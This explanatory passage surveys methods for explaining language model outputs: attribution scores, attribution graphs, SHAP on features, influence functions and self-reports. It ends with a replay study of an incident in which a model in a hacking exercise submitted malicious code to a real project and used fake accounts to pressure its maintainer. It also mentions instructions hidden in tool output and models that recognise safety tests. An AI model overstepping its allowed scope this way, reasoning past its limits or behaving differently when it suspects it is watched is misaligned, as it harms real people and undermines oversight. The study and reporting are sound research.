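*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 1,300 agent runs for testing attribution methods. Each run has a label for the main cause of an action or refusal, and some also have labels for the steps between the cause and the action. In a typical unsafe run, the main cause might be an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The results of two simple methods, one of which removed a single component at a time, varied widely between types of run. Language models helped write the labels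 and people checked them, so agreement with the labels partly measures whether an explanation looks right to a reader.

Looking for one main cause can also mix up different questions. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong booking. The user's request may explain why it called the cancellation tool, while an earlier search result explains where it got the booking number. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that a single ranking makes both look important without showing what each one explains. It also warns that repeatedly changing the input takes more computation as the run gets longer and there are more actions to explain. In a run of 100 steps, testing every step by removing each earlier step in turn would require running the model 4,950 times.

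These scores are most useful for narrowing a search. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger and one web page has by far the highest score, an investigator can remove the page and rerun the agent several times. The reruns are necessary because the attribution held the agent's later thoughts and actions fixed. Without the page, the agent might have taken different steps and still sent the file.

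Low scores for everything in the prompt are harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on something it learned in training, or several passages may have contained the same information. High scores for a reasoning step show that its text made the answer more likely, but not that the model calculated the answer in the way the step describes. Investigating that requires methods that examine the model's internal features.

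## What other evidence can explain a single output of a language model?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". It would not show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or recalled a memorised answer, or which training documents it learned the fact from. To investigate such questions, researchers can examine the model's internal features, trace the output to training data, ask the model for its reasons, or rerun the case with something changed.

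### Internal features and the paths between them

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that uses 30 million internal features in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a single concept, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

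An attribution graph shows which internal features were active for one prompt and how they influenced each other and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using as few active features as possible.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights and any neuron output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.
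3. Hold these fixed and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. A contribution is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection.
4. Remove the parts of the graph that have little effect on the output. This typically removes 90% of the features and errors but only 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these lead to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut that skips "Texas".

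The graph describes the copy, so they tested it by changing the same features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model writes something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model writes "Sacramento" |

The last result is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas but the model named the capital of the state the researchers had substituted.

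Internal features can also reveal plans that are not yet in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the final word, but changing them at other positions did not. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

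These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the largest transcoder replaced the original neurons in a smaller test model, the next token stayed the same for only 50% of prompts. For a single prompt, the method adds back the recorded errors so that the output matches exactly, but nobody can interpret those errors.

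The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had very little influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affected the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention weights to the graphs.

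*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can hide steps in a model's computation. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with direct connections. The penalty that keeps most features inactive encouraged this. For the Dallas prompt, a graph with this flaw would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin", even if the model had used Texas on the way. A step's absence from the graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. The paper found only preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models.

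Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, presents their work.

### SHAP scores for internal features

SHAP can score internal features as well as words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent one layer's activity as a few active features out of 32,768. They then trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive, and used SHAP to explain the predictions.

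The SHAP scores were checked by raising each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measuring the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects across 116 features.

| Comparison | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of score and size of effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Score and effect, including their signs | −0.054 | −0.157 |

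SHAP values were weakly related to how much a feature mattered. They did not reliably indicate whether the feature made "wonderful" more or less likely, since neither correlation in the second row was statistically significant.

Those scores were averages over many sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed also explained 100 sentences one at a time and switched off features that were active in each. The correlations averaged 0.202 and 0.077 for size, and 0.144 and 0.094 for direction. Explaining single sentences gave slightly better information about direction, but the agreement was still poor.

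On the neural network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits with a known effect on sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.792 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only positive or negative word, it scored 0.520.

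The study's main weakness is that it used SHAP to explain the probes but tested the interventions on GPT-2. A probe can use information that GPT-2 ignores when predicting the next word, so SHAP may have described the probes correctly. The results are a good reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model, but they do not show that SHAP would fail on the model's own output.

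### Tracing an output to training data

To find out whether a training document affected an output, one could retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for every document would be impossibly expensive for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

change in output if example i is removed ≈ ∇output · H⁻¹ · ∇lossᵢ

∇lossᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on example i, and ∇output is the gradient of the output being explained. Both describe the effect of small changes to the model's weights. H is the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the weights would move if example i were removed from training.

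Suppose a model has a single weight and outputs that weight for every patient. It learns from three patients who recovered in 2, 4 and 9 days. It minimises half the squared error, so it predicts the average, 5 days. For the third patient, the gradient of the error is 5 − 9 = −4. H is 3 and the gradient of the output is 1.

| Patient removed | Estimated change in prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
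| 2 days | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| 4 days | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 9 days | −1.33 | −2.00 |

The estimates have the right signs and order but are a third too small. With 1,000 patients they would be only 0.1% too small.

The formula is much harder to apply to large language models. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which may not be true of a large network. The best check is to remove the documents with the highest estimates, retrain, and see whether the output changes, but this is usually practical only for small models.

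Repeated information causes the same problem as "1 OR 1". Thousands of documents probably state that Austin is the capital of Texas, so removing any one would change almost nothing, and its influence would be close to zero. Influence estimates are more likely to help when an output depends on a few unusual documents.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to look for training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues describe using Steerling-8B to explain an output through its concepts and then retrieve similar training data. A similar document is a good starting point, but it may not have changed how the model responds.

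There is little evidence so far that people can use this kind of explanation to find faults in a model. Bacha and George used it to find harmful training images, but in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, it did not lead people to rate a faulty model below a normal one.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can describe its reasons in words, but the description is another output of the same model and may not be faithful.

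In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP values with models' own descriptions of how features affect their predictions. They gave four small open models financial records and asked for the probability that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay a loan, or a finance worker's licence would expire. They computed SHAP values for 250 records per task. Separately, they gave each model the name of a feature and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative.

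They counted a feature's actual effect as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the feature's value (a correlation above 0.1), negative if they tended to fall (below −0.1), and neutral otherwise. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with SHAP, averaged over the three tasks. Guessing would agree about 33% of the time.

| Model | Answer only | Answer with a brief explanation |
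|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models based their answers on the words in a feature's name, such as "profit", rather than on how they used the numbers. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

The study is weaker evidence about explanations of single outputs. The models described each feature in general, without seeing a record, and the question did not clearly ask about their own predictions. A model might correctly say that debt makes bankruptcy more likely and still misuse the debt figure. The models were also poor at the tasks, and the comparison covered only 47 features. The study does show that a model's general account of what matters can be a bad guide to its predictions.

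A reasoning trace is closer to the output because the model writes it while working on the task, but it can still leave out important steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Texas without writing it down. A model that does write its reasons may also give bad ones. One way to test a stated reason is to change the facts it refers to and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Replaying an incident

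In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

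Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and stated that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack:

1. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code, and had it summarise its work so far, as models often do in long tasks.
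2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses from websites and other tools.
4. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.
5. They repeated this with random selections of the edits and compared the rates of attacks and answers.

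With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit instruction therefore had a large effect, while evidence that the maintainer was real had no detectable effect. The attack was therefore probably not a simple mistake about the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

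The model's arguments support this interpretation. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared.

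But the answers to direct questions do not show what the model concluded while it was attacking. During the task, it sometimes wrote that the maintainer was simulated, even when the summary contradicted this. Many runs contained no reasoning about harm, and across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs mentioned possible harm to real people or systems.

The stated reason was more plausible in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude had been given a false premise, so it was at least partly reasonable for it to conclude that it was in a simulation.

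Replaying a case resembles LIME, since both change the input and observe the effect, but they differ in what they change and measure:

| | LIME | AISI's replays |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Removes random words or patches | Adds realistic information chosen by researchers |
| Measurement | The model's score for one output | How often a behaviour occurs over many steps |
| Result | A score for each part of the input | A rate for each version of the case |

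Realistic edits avoid the broken sentences that LIME can create, and rerunning the model captures effects that an attribution misses when it holds the response fixed. However, researchers can only test causes they think of, and a single rerun is weak evidence when the model's behaviour varies between runs. Even with 25 runs, if 3 contain attacks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

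The model may also notice that it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it showed more awareness that it might be in a safety test, so its better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

To see whether the incident was isolated, they also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5's mainly cited harm or the limits of the exercise, so a low attack rate can have different explanations.

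### Models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues argue that developers should build models to be interpretable instead of trying to explain them afterwards. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that an explanation method's measurements are meaningful. LIME and SHAP, for example, hide words, which can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data.

Steerling-8B, from their company Guide Labs, learned to fill in masked tokens, so a hidden token is a normal input for it. The model also has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output. Each token's logit is an exact sum:

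logit = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of everything else

Suppose the logit of "doctor" is 5. The concept "medicine" contributes 3, "hospitals" contributes 1 and everything else contributes 1. Removing "medicine" at that layer lowers the logit to 2. Developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept this way to change the model's behaviour without retraining it.

Building the model this way required labelled concepts, so Guide Labs developed a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer reduced performance only slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

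This is good evidence that an interpretable model can be useful, but other explanation methods are still necessary. Some already avoid strange inputs. ContextCite usually removes whole sentences, Shilpika and colleagues average over likely replacement words, and AISI's replays add plausible information. People also need explanations for models already in use, including Claude and GPT models that were not built this way.

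Even if a model was trained on masked tokens, a single score for "bad" from removing words would hide how the word's effect depends on "not". The exact sum covers only the last step, so it shows that "medicine" raised the logit of "doctor", but not how the earlier layers identified the text as being about medicine. Some of the logit may also come from the unlabelled remainder, and a concept's label may be inaccurate.
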